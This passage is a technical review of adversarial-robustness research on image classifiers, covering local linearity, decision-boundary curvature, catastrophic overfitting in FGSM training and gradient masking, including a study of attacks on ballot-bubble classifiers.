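The value of f(η) had no visible relation to the actual change in the logit, f(x + η) − f(x). This rules out a single linear function for all inputs, but the test is much stricter than FGSM requires. Calculating f(η) meant giving the network the perturbation without the photograph, and that input is very far from x. Even the simple classifier f(x) = w·x + b fails the test unless b is zero, because f(η) includes b, while b cancels out of f(x + η) − f(x).

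In a local test, Luo and colleagues drew a straight line between the logit at x and the logit at x + 2η, where η was the smallest harmful perturbation they had found. They then compared the logit at x + η with the midpoint of that line. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than in the global test. As the perturbations grew, the logit stopped changing at a steady rate, which the researchers attribute to more ReLUs switching off.

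This is good evidence that the response is much straighter near an image than globally, but it does not directly test the FGSM forecast. FGSM extends the slope at x, whereas Luo and colleagues fitted their line to the true values at both ends. An S-shaped curve could pass through the line's midpoint and still have a misleading slope at the start. They also tracked only the correct class, but the margin depends on competing classes too.

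The location of the perturbation also mattered. On AlexNet, the part that fell on the object reduced accuracy almost as much by itself as the full perturbation, while the background part alone left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. Luo and colleagues propose that networks respond linearly to changes in regions where they recognise an object, and perhaps nonlinearly elsewhere. The result suggests that the network's effective weights move with the object, which cannot happen in a single linear classifier. It doesn't show that the response to the background is nonlinear, because a linear response with a very small slope would also leave accuracy high.

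Their local linear model also led them to a defence, cropping the image to the object. If the network's response is linear near an image, the score after cropping is the sum of a part due to the photograph and a part due to the perturbation. Networks learn to recognise objects, but not perturbations, at different positions and scales, so cropping should weaken only the perturbation's part. On AlexNet, the smallest perturbations cut top-five accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping restored it to 78.0%.

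Perturbations had to be about five times larger to cause an error after cropping. This result is more informative than recovery from the smallest possible perturbation, which leaves an image just across the boundary, where almost any disturbance might return it. The network failed again when the researchers designed a new perturbation for the cropped image.

Melamed and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using the slope at the original image to forecast every logit along the path. In the examples they plotted, the actual logits stayed close to the forecast up to the adversarial example. The logits changed less linearly for an image on which AutoAttack had failed. Melamed and colleagues suggest that images are harder to attack when the logits change less linearly on the way to an error. If so, studying only successful attacks overstates how linear networks are.

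### The shape of the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far away the boundary is and how much it bends. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and continued until they had 50 directions.

They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with L2 perturbations of 0.5. Dividing their published accuracies by each network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of images, out of 100, that a perturbation of a given size in the first or tenth direction could make the network misclassify.

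| L2 size | Ordinary: 1st direction | Ordinary: 10th direction | Adversarial training: 1st direction | Adversarial training: 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary was almost as close in the tenth direction as in the first. The researchers also sampled random directions between the ones they had found, and the distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they included more dimensions. This is evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points. However, they left out directions where the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of those sampled for the ordinary network, so the average distance may be larger than they reported. The table also uses only minimum distances, so it doesn't show whether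 the label stays wrong past the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues measured how much the boundary bends by calculating its principal curvatures. A curvature of κ means the boundary bends like a circle of radius 1/κ, and a curvature of zero means it is flat. For images with 3,072 inputs, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. The calculation needs second derivatives, which are zero within each piece of a ReLU network and undefined at the bends, so the researchers trained networks with a smoother activation function. Their results therefore cannot be compared directly with counts of linear pieces.

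At every boundary point examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Near images, the ordinary network's boundary curved away on average, which means the wrong class's region bulges towards the image. A straight path can enter such a bulge and leave on the other side, which is impossible with a linear classifier. But the curvature at one point doesn't show how deep the wrong class's region is.

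Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every principal curvature should be 1. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150 on average, and one by Poole and colleagues was off by 0.1. An error of 0.1 would be expected if the formula returned nine correct values and one extra zero, and the same pattern fits every sphere in the test. One extra zero would hardly matter with thousands of inputs. The thesis formula, which had the much larger error, omits the step of scaling the gradient to length 1.

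### What adversarial training does to linearity

Several studies find that adversarial training makes networks more linear. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries, especially near images. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted linear pieces along FGSM lines on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network typically had 1.48 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a PGD-trained one, and 3.37 times as many as a DiffAI-trained one.

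MNIST is a partial exception. The ordinary network had about three times as many pieces as the DiffAI-trained network, but only 0.88 times as many as the PGD-trained one. PGD training made the network slightly less linear by this measure, although it presumably also made it more robust.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured the error of the linear forecast for a layer near the network's output. The researchers moved images increasingly far in random and adversarial directions and recorded the distance between the actual and predicted activations. This distance was significantly smaller in networks with adversarial training. But the distance is absolute, and adversarial training also tends to shrink the whole response, which would reduce the distance even if the shape of the response stayed the same. A relative measure such as α avoids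 this problem.

A network with a linear response can still be robust if its margin falls slowly as the perturbation grows. This explains how networks become more robust as they become more linear, even though the original explanation for adversarial examples was that networks are too linear. Suppose two networks both give an image a margin of 0.8, and both margins fall in straight lines. If the first margin falls by 4 for each unit of perturbation and the second by 1, the networks' boundaries are at distances of 0.2 and 0.8. Both responses are equally linear, but the second network can withstand a perturbation four times as large.

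Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer linear pieces make a network robust or whether some other factor causes both. Melamed and colleagues cite studies in which training networks to be more linear made them more robust, which suggests that linearity has some effect of its own. But such training could also reduce the slope.

A straight response near an image can also give a misleading estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes how, late in training, a network can become almost constant around its training images, with most of its bends near the decision boundary. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and falls with a slope of 0.1 for a distance of 0.5, then with a slope of 2. Extrapolating linearly from the image puts the boundary at a distance of 10, but the margin reaches zero at about 0.98. The small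 gradients near the image also make errors harder for PGD to find, so part of the apparent robustness may reflect a weaker attack.

Smooth behaviour during an attack may not indicate how robust a network is either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two networks adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average losses rose in nearly the same way over 20 steps of PGD and ended 0.052 apart, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by nearly 60 percentage points.

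But those losses and accuracies cannot describe the same attacked images. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. At the lower accuracy, 8.35%, the network is wrong on 91.65% of images, so its average loss must be at least 0.64. Yet one of the final losses was 0.388 and the other was at most 0.440. The similar curves may come from a weaker attack than the one used to measure the accuracies.

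### Distance and direction

The sharpest disagreement comes from using different measures. The scores can stay close to a straight line even when the path crosses thousands of linear pieces and the gradient changes a lot. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring over different distances, because a perturbation of the same size can be large for one network and small for another.

On CIFAR-10, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74. In Paiton and colleagues' tests, a perturbation of 0.25, about one-seventh as long, fooled the ordinary network on 98 of 100 images. The network with adversarial training needed a perturbation of 2 to be fooled on 97 images. An FGSM path of 8/255 therefore extends far beyond the nearest boundary of an ordinary network but may end close to the boundary of a robust one. Sotoudeh and Thakur's illustrated example uses a perturbation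 of 3%, which is roughly 8/255 if it refers to the pixel range. In that case, their 250% error for the gradient could come from a path that extends well past the network's closest adversarial examples, whereas Melamed and colleagues tested only robust networks.

Reporting only the L-infinity norm can hide such differences. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the linear approximation of the loss gets worse as a perturbation's L2 norm grows, even if its L-infinity norm stays fixed. The paper uses this to explain why a network trained on FGSM examples can suddenly lose its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget helps prevent this at moderate budgets, but not at larger ones.

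The random start shortens the perturbation because some pixels no longer reach the limit. For a step of 1.25ε, the typical L2 norm falls by about 11%. If such a small reduction prevents the failure, as the paper argues, the linear approximation must already be near the edge of its useful range at these budgets. Cubuk and colleagues' linear forecasts also became less accurate as perturbations grew.

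Studies largely agree that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones, whether researchers count linear pieces on CIFAR-10, track the gradient in robust networks, or measure the curvature of the decision boundary. Tests with random noise therefore make a network seem more linear than it is in the directions attackers use.

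## When a large perturbation leaves the correct label in place

Many large perturbations cause no error because they point in a direction that barely affects the margin, or in one that raises it. Both can happen in a linear classifier. Once a growing perturbation has caused an error in a linear classifier, scaling it up further cannot restore the correct label, but in networks trained on FGSM examples it sometimes does, even within a budget of 8/255.

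### Why random noise has to be so much larger

Random noise rarely changes a label at the sizes that adversarial perturbations need. For a linear classifier with two classes, the difference in size follows from a short calculation. Let v be the difference between the two weight vectors. A perturbation with L2 norm r in the direction u, where u has length 1, changes the gap between the logits by

r(v·u) = r‖v‖₂ cos θ,

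where θ is the angle between u and v. The best-aligned perturbation points directly against v, so cos θ is −1.

Suppose u is random, with every direction equally likely. Its n squared components add up to 1, so its squared component along v averages 1/n, and cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size. Noise must therefore be about √n times as long as the best-aligned perturbation to change the gap by the same amount. For the earlier image with 150,528 numbers, √n is about 388.

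Even at 388 times the minimum length, random noise causes an error only about 16% of the time. Half of all random directions raise the margin, and noise in those directions never reaches the boundary. If the pixel limits are ignored, the error rate of a two-class linear classifier under random noise therefore approaches but cannot exceed 50%. The error rate can go higher with many classes, because a random direction is likely to raise the score of at least one wrong class relative to that of the correct class.

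The factor of √n holds for any weights under the L2 norm. Under an L-infinity budget, the factor between FGSM and noise that randomly moves each pixel up or down by ε is ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂. This equals √n only if all the weights have the same magnitude. If they follow a normal distribution, it is about 20% lower, or 310 for the same image.

On a pixel scale of 255 steps, Szymkowiak and colleagues' first DeepFool steps changed ImageNet photographs by a root-mean-square average of about a tenth of a step. If a linear classifier's boundary lay at that distance, random noise would have to change pixels by about 39 steps to reach it, and noise that large would be easy to see.

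The gap between the best-aligned perturbation and the random noise needed to change the label should also widen with resolution. As images grow, the best-aligned perturbation needs to change each pixel less, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observed in deep networks. The random noise needed stays the same size per pixel if the average weight shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of pixels.

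An attacker who can choose any direction within even a small subspace does much better than random noise. Suppose the subspace is random and has k dimensions. The part of v inside it typically has length ‖v‖₂√(k/n), so the attacker needs a perturbation √(n/k) times as large as the minimum. If k is 1% of the 150,528 dimensions, that factor is only 10.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the √(n/k) rule to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary between each pair of classes is flat enough. The overall boundary may still have corners where several classes meet. Paiton and colleagues found that distances in randomly sampled directions grew less than proportionally with the number of adversarial dimensions. This is compatible with the rule, since a flat boundary would make the distances grow like the square root of that number.

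A network that keeps the correct label under heavy noise behaves as the linear view predicts. If the correct class occupied a small ball centred on the image, every direction would reach an error at the same distance, and noise would cause an error at the same size as an adversarial perturbation. A large gap between the two sizes rules out that shape but not a curved boundary, since many curved boundaries are also close to the image in a few directions and distant in most.

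### Perturbations built to keep the label

An attacker can also search for large perturbations that keep the label. In a two-class linear classifier, this takes one step. Reversing every sign in the FGSM perturbation raises the margin by as much as the original would have lowered it, and a larger step raises it further.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, tried this on ImageNet classifiers. Their basic attack repeats

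x_{t+1} = x_t − α · sign(∇L(x_t)),

which is a PGD step with the sign reversed and no projection to keep the image near the original. They want the result to look nothing like the original, so the perturbation size is a target to reach and not a limit. They count an attack as successful when the network still gives the altered image its original label. Their "success rate" is therefore the network's accuracy, whereas the success rate of an ordinary attack counts errors.

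The researchers attacked 1,000 photographs that all four of their networks had classified correctly. On the Inception v3 network, 250-step attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time at perturbation sizes below 16/255. At 80/255, the success rate ranged from about 65% to 91%, depending on the version of the attack. Some versions follow the gradient itself instead of its sign, and some use momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths the path.

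| Version of the attack | Label kept at 80/255, 250 steps | Label kept at 80/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of gradient | 81% | 97% |
| Sign with momentum | 91% | 92% |
| Gradient | 65% | 92% |
| Gradient with momentum | 87% | 95% |

The drop at large sizes is partly a failure of the search, since running it for 400 steps recovered much of the drop. Giving past gradients more weight raised the success rate of both momentum versions to 99% with only 250 steps. So large label-preserving perturbations exist for nearly all of these images on this network, even where a particular search misses them. Success varied more on the other networks, ranging at 80/255 with 250 steps from 43.5% for one version on Inception-ResNet v2 to 94.4% for another on Inception v4.

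A large change to an image should sometimes keep the label, as when one photograph of a dog replaces another. These altered images, however, no longer show a recognisable object, so "correct" means only that the label matches the starting photograph. The images were badly blurred at 40/255, and at 80/255, after more than 100 steps, nothing useful remained visible. The three networks not used in the attack gave the original label to fewer than 5% of the heavily altered images. Nie and colleagues conclude that each network's region for a class extends much too far from real images and should shrink.

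A linear classifier would also keep its label far from real images, so the high success rates are not evidence against the linearity assumption. The number of steps is stronger evidence against it. Nie and colleagues rejected one-step methods because they considered a linear approximation unworkable over such distances, and at 80/255 even 100 steps often produced the wrong label. A multi-class linear classifier can also need several steps, but the need for hundreds of small steps suggests that the gradient changes a lot along the way.

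The exact distance is uncertain. A similarity score in the study implies that the sign-based attack made a root-mean-square change of more than 100 on the 0–255 pixel scale. That is impossible if no pixel changed by more than 80, so at least one of these numbers must use a different scale.

### How FGSM training creates a return to the correct label

Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, but it can fail suddenly. In this failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch (one pass through the training images), while accuracy under FGSM rises.

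For each image in a training batch, the method computes one full-size FGSM step. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the endpoints correctly, without checking the points in between. This is safe as long as the margin falls steadily along each path, because the margin is then smallest at the endpoint, and a network that classifies the endpoint correctly also classifies the shorter steps correctly.

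An update can instead raise the margin at the endpoint but leave a dip before it, where the margin is negative. The one-pixel network in the first section has such a dip. A step of 0.3 lands in it, and a step of 0.5 passes over it. FGSM training can't directly remove the dip because the attack keeps jumping past it to points the network already classifies correctly, so points in the dip never enter the training data. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can stop inside the dip.

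Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, measured these dips on CIFAR-10 with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. For each image that a network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, they tested 100 points along the path between the two versions. They defined "distortion" as the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of those points.

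In one run, distortion appeared at the 22nd epoch, just as PGD accuracy on the training images dropped. The distortion later vanished and the network recovered, but a second collapse after about 70 epochs was permanent. Networks trained with two-step PGD, or with a seven-step method called TRADES, had zero distortion throughout, so if they labeled an image correctly at the full step, they reliably did so at the sampled shorter steps too.

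The table shows test accuracy at the end of training. The one-step method starts from a random point near the image. Kim and colleagues' version with checkpoints tests three points along each path and trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong.

| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| One step with checkpoints | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
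| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% |

After the collapse, the network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on ordinary photographs. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images it already classified correctly, accuracy stayed at 84.4%. The other 10.7 percentage points must therefore come from images that the network got wrong without the perturbation and right with it, even though the perturbation was large and chosen to cause errors.

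Checkpoints prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the missing intermediate points matter. Smaller perturbations alone did not prevent it. When Kim and colleagues used ordinary one-step training and perturbed every image by the checkpoint method's average perturbation size at each epoch, the network still collapsed.

They also compared the rise in loss after a full FGSM step δ with its linear forecast, ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, by calculating

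γ = L(x + δ) − L(x) − ε‖∇L(x)‖₁.

The average γ over the 50,000 training images became negative when the network collapsed. This is stronger evidence of nonlinearity than an ordinary prediction error, because a linear classifier could not produce it without clipping. The usual loss is a convex function of a linear classifier's input, so it rises at least as much as its starting slope predicts, and γ can be negative only if clipping shortens the step. Clipping is unlikely to explain the negative average, since it affects every network and those that did not collapse had few negative values.

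### The most harmful step is about a fifth of the full length

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy at different distances along the FGSM direction. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed around the 13th epoch. Before the collapse, accuracy fell as the perturbation grew. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length (1.6/255) and rose as the perturbation grew further.

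They then tracked the errors caused by steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length through the rest of training. After the collapse, the 20% step always caused the most errors. Anyone who tested only the full step would think this network robust, although its worst-case error at 8/255 is almost 100%.

Other studies found similar signs. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same kind of dip in an FGSM-trained network. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the perturbations from a ten-step attack became shorter as a network collapsed. A two-step version of that attack also revealed the change, even though it fooled the network on only 16% of attempts.

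A linear classifier can't return to the correct label in this way, so the linearity assumption fails in these networks within 8/255, a budget that researchers normally treat as small. Unlike many of the bends that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted, this failure is large enough to change the label. But these networks were trained with FGSM, and ordinary networks may not behave the same way.

Making a network more linear also prevents the collapse. GradAlign does this by rewarding alignment between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. In Kim and colleagues' tests, networks trained with GradAlign kept 31.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.1% for the one-step method alone. The local-linearisation method from 2022 also removed the dip. FGSM training therefore seems to depend on the network being nearly linear at the scale of the training step, but it can destroy that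 near-linearity unless something maintains it.

### What triggers the collapse

Kim and colleagues suspect that the dips cause the collapse, but Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results suggest that the collapse comes first. They resumed training just before the collapse and tested the network batch by batch. For the first 140 batches, longer steps did more damage, as usual. Over roughly the next 250, PGD accuracy fell to zero while accuracy after the 20%, 60% and 100% steps rose to nearly the same level. Perturbation size hardly mattered in this period, because the FGSM direction did little harm at any of the three lengths. Accuracy after the 20% step started to fall only later.

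On this evidence, FGSM first stopped pointing towards nearby errors, and the dip along its path formed later. Testing only three lengths could have missed a narrow dip, but cross-sections for one image during this period also showed no error along the FGSM direction.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, also found an early change in the direction of the perturbation. The cosine similarity between the one-step perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy collapsed. In a two-class linear classifier, the two perturbations would keep pointing in the same direction.

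The length of the training step matters. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks with plain FGSM steps of different lengths and tested them all with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy fell from 36.4% with a training step of 5/255 to 0.1% with a step of 6/255. Starting from a random point raised the largest safe training budget from 5/255 to 8/255. This fits the explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation.

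Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli took random-start perturbations computed with a step of up to 0.75ε and stretched them to the L2 norm of a plain FGSM step. At ε = 8/255, training with plain FGSM collapsed, but training with the stretched perturbations did not. They also tried a random start without the projection that normally trims the result to the budget, which raised the safe limit to 11/255. These untrimmed perturbations are typically about 15% longer than plain FGSM steps at the same ε if the start and the gradient's sign are unrelated, so shorter perturbations cannot account for the improvement.

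The evidence also went against two other proposals. One was that a random start helps because it lets each pixel change take any value within the budget, but a version restricted to a few fixed values did equally well, with both reaching 42.7% accuracy under PGD. The other was that more varied perturbations prevent the collapse, but some training runs collapsed much earlier than others even though their perturbations had been equally varied beforehand.

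The training images also affect when a network collapses. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into groups by the size of each image's loss gradient and trained a network on each group. As the training step grew, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. Pan found that, within a single collapse, images with small margins tended to lose their robustness earliest. In the linear formula, a small gap or a large gradient puts an image closer to the boundary, so both results suggest that collapse starts with the images that a full step pushes farthest past the boundary.

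Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Over 100 batches, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. A running average of recent weights stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore put little pressure on the weights to move back.

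The small percentage change in loss may hide a sizeable improvement in the network. The training used label smoothing, which replaces fully certain target labels with less certain ones and so keeps the loss well above zero even when the predictions are as good as possible. Resetting the weights to their running average rescued a more elaborate one-step method but not plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifted too. Pan accepts that the assumption of unbiased drift fails in that case.

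Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that the network learns to identify the label from the perturbation. They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden pattern. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so its perturbation can carry information about that label. This mechanism would explain why FGSM corrected some errors in Kim and colleagues' network. It could also explain why short steps are worse, if they move the image towards an error but produce a pattern too faint for the network to detect.

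To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages perturbations for the same class from resembling one another. At a budget of 16/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained without the penalty ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. With the penalty, its accuracy was 44.2% under FGSM and 34.0% under PGD. The penalty also prevented the collapse in PGD accuracy with a second network design and on CIFAR-100.

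This supports the backdoor explanation, but the penalty might also stabilise training just by changing the gradients. The researchers found that after a collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so any pattern that identifies the class must be a small part of each perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network also loses nearly all the features that several classes share. This loss could be a cause or a result of the collapse.

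Catastrophic overfitting does not always make short steps more harmful than long ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network on single DeepFool steps, which adapt their length to the estimated distance to the decision boundary. The network's accuracy under PGD fell to zero over about 30 epochs, but longer perturbations in the DeepFool direction remained more harmful than shorter ones. The training attack stopped working because its steps had become too short. A collapse in PGD accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the correct label returns at larger sizes.

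## When a larger budget makes a gradient attack fail

A gradient attack can fool a network at one budget and fail at a larger one because it may return a different image, even though worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows. In the FGSM-trained networks of the previous section, the reversal came from the network itself, whose output moved back towards the correct label as the perturbation grew. In other cases, the loss, the step size or the computer's arithmetic causes the reversal, which then provides little information about the network.

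Many of these failures are forms of gradient masking, in which gradients are zero or misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways defences cause it: using operations with no useful derivative or with unstable arithmetic, adding randomness, and chaining so many computations that gradients vanish or explode. The paper examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found masking in seven. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

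### A gradient that rounds to zero

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Busting the Paper Ballot* that masking can also occur in ordinary networks with no defence. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. Each bubble was a greyscale image of 40 by 50 pixels, labelled "mark" or "blank". The classifiers were standard designs, not the ones in real vote-counting machines.

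The attacks used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Its gradient with respect to the logits is

∂L/∂z = p − y,

where z is the list of logits, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other.

For one image of a mark, a ResNet-20 network produced logits of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "blank". To turn these into probabilities, the computer raises e to the power of each logit, which gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²², and divides each result by their sum. A standard 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so the computed sum equals the first value, and the probability of "mark" comes out as exactly 1. The probability of "blank" should be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest number the format stores at full precision, 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the calculation rounded it to 0.

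The gradient at the output is then (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). The computer finds each pixel's gradient by multiplying backwards through the layers, so a zero gradient at the output makes every pixel's gradient zero.

A second mark that looked much the same had logits of 18.516 and −18.059. Its probability of "blank" was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer could store without rounding it to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full-sized step even when the gradient is this small, but no step when the gradient is exactly zero.

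This failure can also occur with a linear classifier. Multiplying all its logits by ten does not move the decision boundary, but it would turn a gap of 9.8 between two logits into 98, and the cross-entropy gradient could round to zero. The classifier would then seem more robust only because its logits were larger.

Mahmood and colleagues note that zeros can become more frequent with a lower-precision number format, which common software uses to speed up networks. They did not test 64-bit numbers, which can store values down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸ and so would not have rounded the probability of "blank" in the first example to zero.

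### Robust accuracy that rises with the budget

To measure the effect, Mahmood and colleagues ran APGD on 500 marks and 500 blanks that each classifier had labelled correctly. They ran it once with cross-entropy loss and once with the negative of the margin, which is the wrong class's logit minus the correct one's. The gradient of this second loss with respect to the logits is −1 for the correct class and +1 for the other, however far apart the logits are.

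The table gives robust accuracy for three classifiers whose training data included artificial borderline marks. The support vector machine (SVM) is linear, while VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are deep convolutional networks.

| Classifier | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Cross-entropy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear SVM | Logit difference | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |
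| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy as its loss, APGD made VGG-16 misclassify every bubble at a budget of 64/255 but failed on 45.3% of them at 255/255. ResNet-20's accuracy under the same attack rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255. When APGD used the logit difference as its loss instead, VGG-16's accuracy fell to zero and stayed there as the budget grew, and ResNet-20's was zero at every budget.

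On VGG-16, cross-entropy did slightly better than the logit difference at 16/255 and 32/255, so the logit difference is not always the stronger loss. It did much better only at 255/255, as one would expect if cross-entropy works well until its gradient disappears.

The SVM serves as a control. It had no zero gradients on the bubbles tested, and both losses gave it the same curve. Its accuracy stays near 50% over a range of budgets because a perturbation of 4/255 makes it classify every blank as a mark, while it still classifies nearly all the real marks correctly until the budget exceeds 32/255. The images, the budgets and APGD therefore do not cause the rise on their own. But the SVM differs from the networks in many ways, so comparing the two losses on the same network gives stronger evidence.

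Counts of zero gradients fit this explanation closely. In a separate test, the researchers recorded whether the gradient was zero at PGD's first step. On SimpleCNN, a small convolutional network trained on the same data, it was zero for 498 of 500 marks and for none of the blanks. When they attacked SimpleCNN using APGD with cross-entropy, its accuracy stayed at 49.8% at both 32/255 and 64/255, as it would if the attack never changed those 498 marks. With the logit difference as the loss, accuracy was zero at both budgets.

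On ResNet-20, 179 of 1,000 bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, and the network's accuracy under PGD was 16.6% at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. PGD apparently made the network misclassify nearly every bubble it could perturb and left the others unchanged.

One likely reason APGD did worse as the budget grew is that it usually starts from a random point within the budget, and its first step can be as long as twice the budget. A larger budget can therefore move the image further at the start, into a region where the network is very confident of the correct label and the gradient is zero. Zero gradients at the original image cannot explain the decline. Mahmood and colleagues attribute it to poor gradient estimates in general but did not trace the paths of individual images, so the role of the starting point and first step remains a conjecture.

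### Steps that are too long and searches that are too short

An attack with a working gradient can also fail if its steps are too long, and evaluators often make the step size proportional to the budget. For example, *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026) uses ten PGD steps, each a quarter of ε.

In the first section, two-step PGD with a larger budget stepped past the pixel values that the one-pixel network misclassifies. Ten-step PGD can fail in the same way under this step-size rule. With ε = 0.36, each step is 0.09, and a pixel that starts at 0.2 ends up alternating between 0.47 and 0.56, both of which the network misclassifies.

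With ε = 1, each step is 0.25, and the pixel alternates between 0.45 and 0.7, of which only 0.45 causes an error. The pixel is at 0.7 after the tenth step, and would be there again after ninety more steps of the same length.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found overshooting in a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255. Its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% at 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255, while PGD reduced it to 0% at both budgets. Along the gradient direction, the loss rose sharply near the image and then quickly fell, so FGSM's single long step passed over the peak. This is the catastrophic overfitting described in the previous section.

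A gradient attack that takes many short steps can get stuck at a local optimum, an image from which no small change raises the loss even though an image with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. A larger budget can make this more likely. Under a small budget, some pixels reach the limit and stop while others keep changing, which may lead the search to a misclassified image. If the budget is larger, those pixels keep changing too, and the search may end at a different local optimum that the network still classifies correctly.

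Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) observed a similar reversal in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They fixed the L1 budget and varied a cap on how much each pixel value could change. Raising the cap allows new perturbations without ruling out old ones, so worst-case error cannot fall. But on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, APGD succeeded on 78.75% of 800 images with a cap of 32/255 and only 63.50% with no cap.

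L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes on a few pixel values, and a cap forces them to spread the changes out. That may have steered the search away from poor optima. The capped runs also used a different routine to keep the perturbation within its limits, which might have contributed.

Shirian and colleagues tested whether more searching would close such gaps by repeating APGD from different random starts on another ImageNet network, ResNet-50. After one run, the attack succeeded on 92.71% of 700 images with a cap of 64/255 and on 88.71% without a cap. After five runs, the figures were 94.43% and 92.43%, so the gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2. This is good evidence that too little searching caused part of the gap, but it does not explain the rest. A different attack with 500 steps still had a gap of 4.71 points.

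After five runs, the attack had succeeded on 18 images only with the cap and on 4 only without it. The 18 capped perturbations are also allowed when there is no cap, so adding them raises the uncapped success rate from 92.43% to 95.0% without further searching.

### When the printer changes the perturbation

Mahmood and colleagues also found non-monotone results that the search did not cause. They used the logit-difference loss to perturb blank bubbles so that a classifier would label them as marks. They then printed the bubbles on a laser printer, scanned them, and passed the scans through a denoising network before classifying them.

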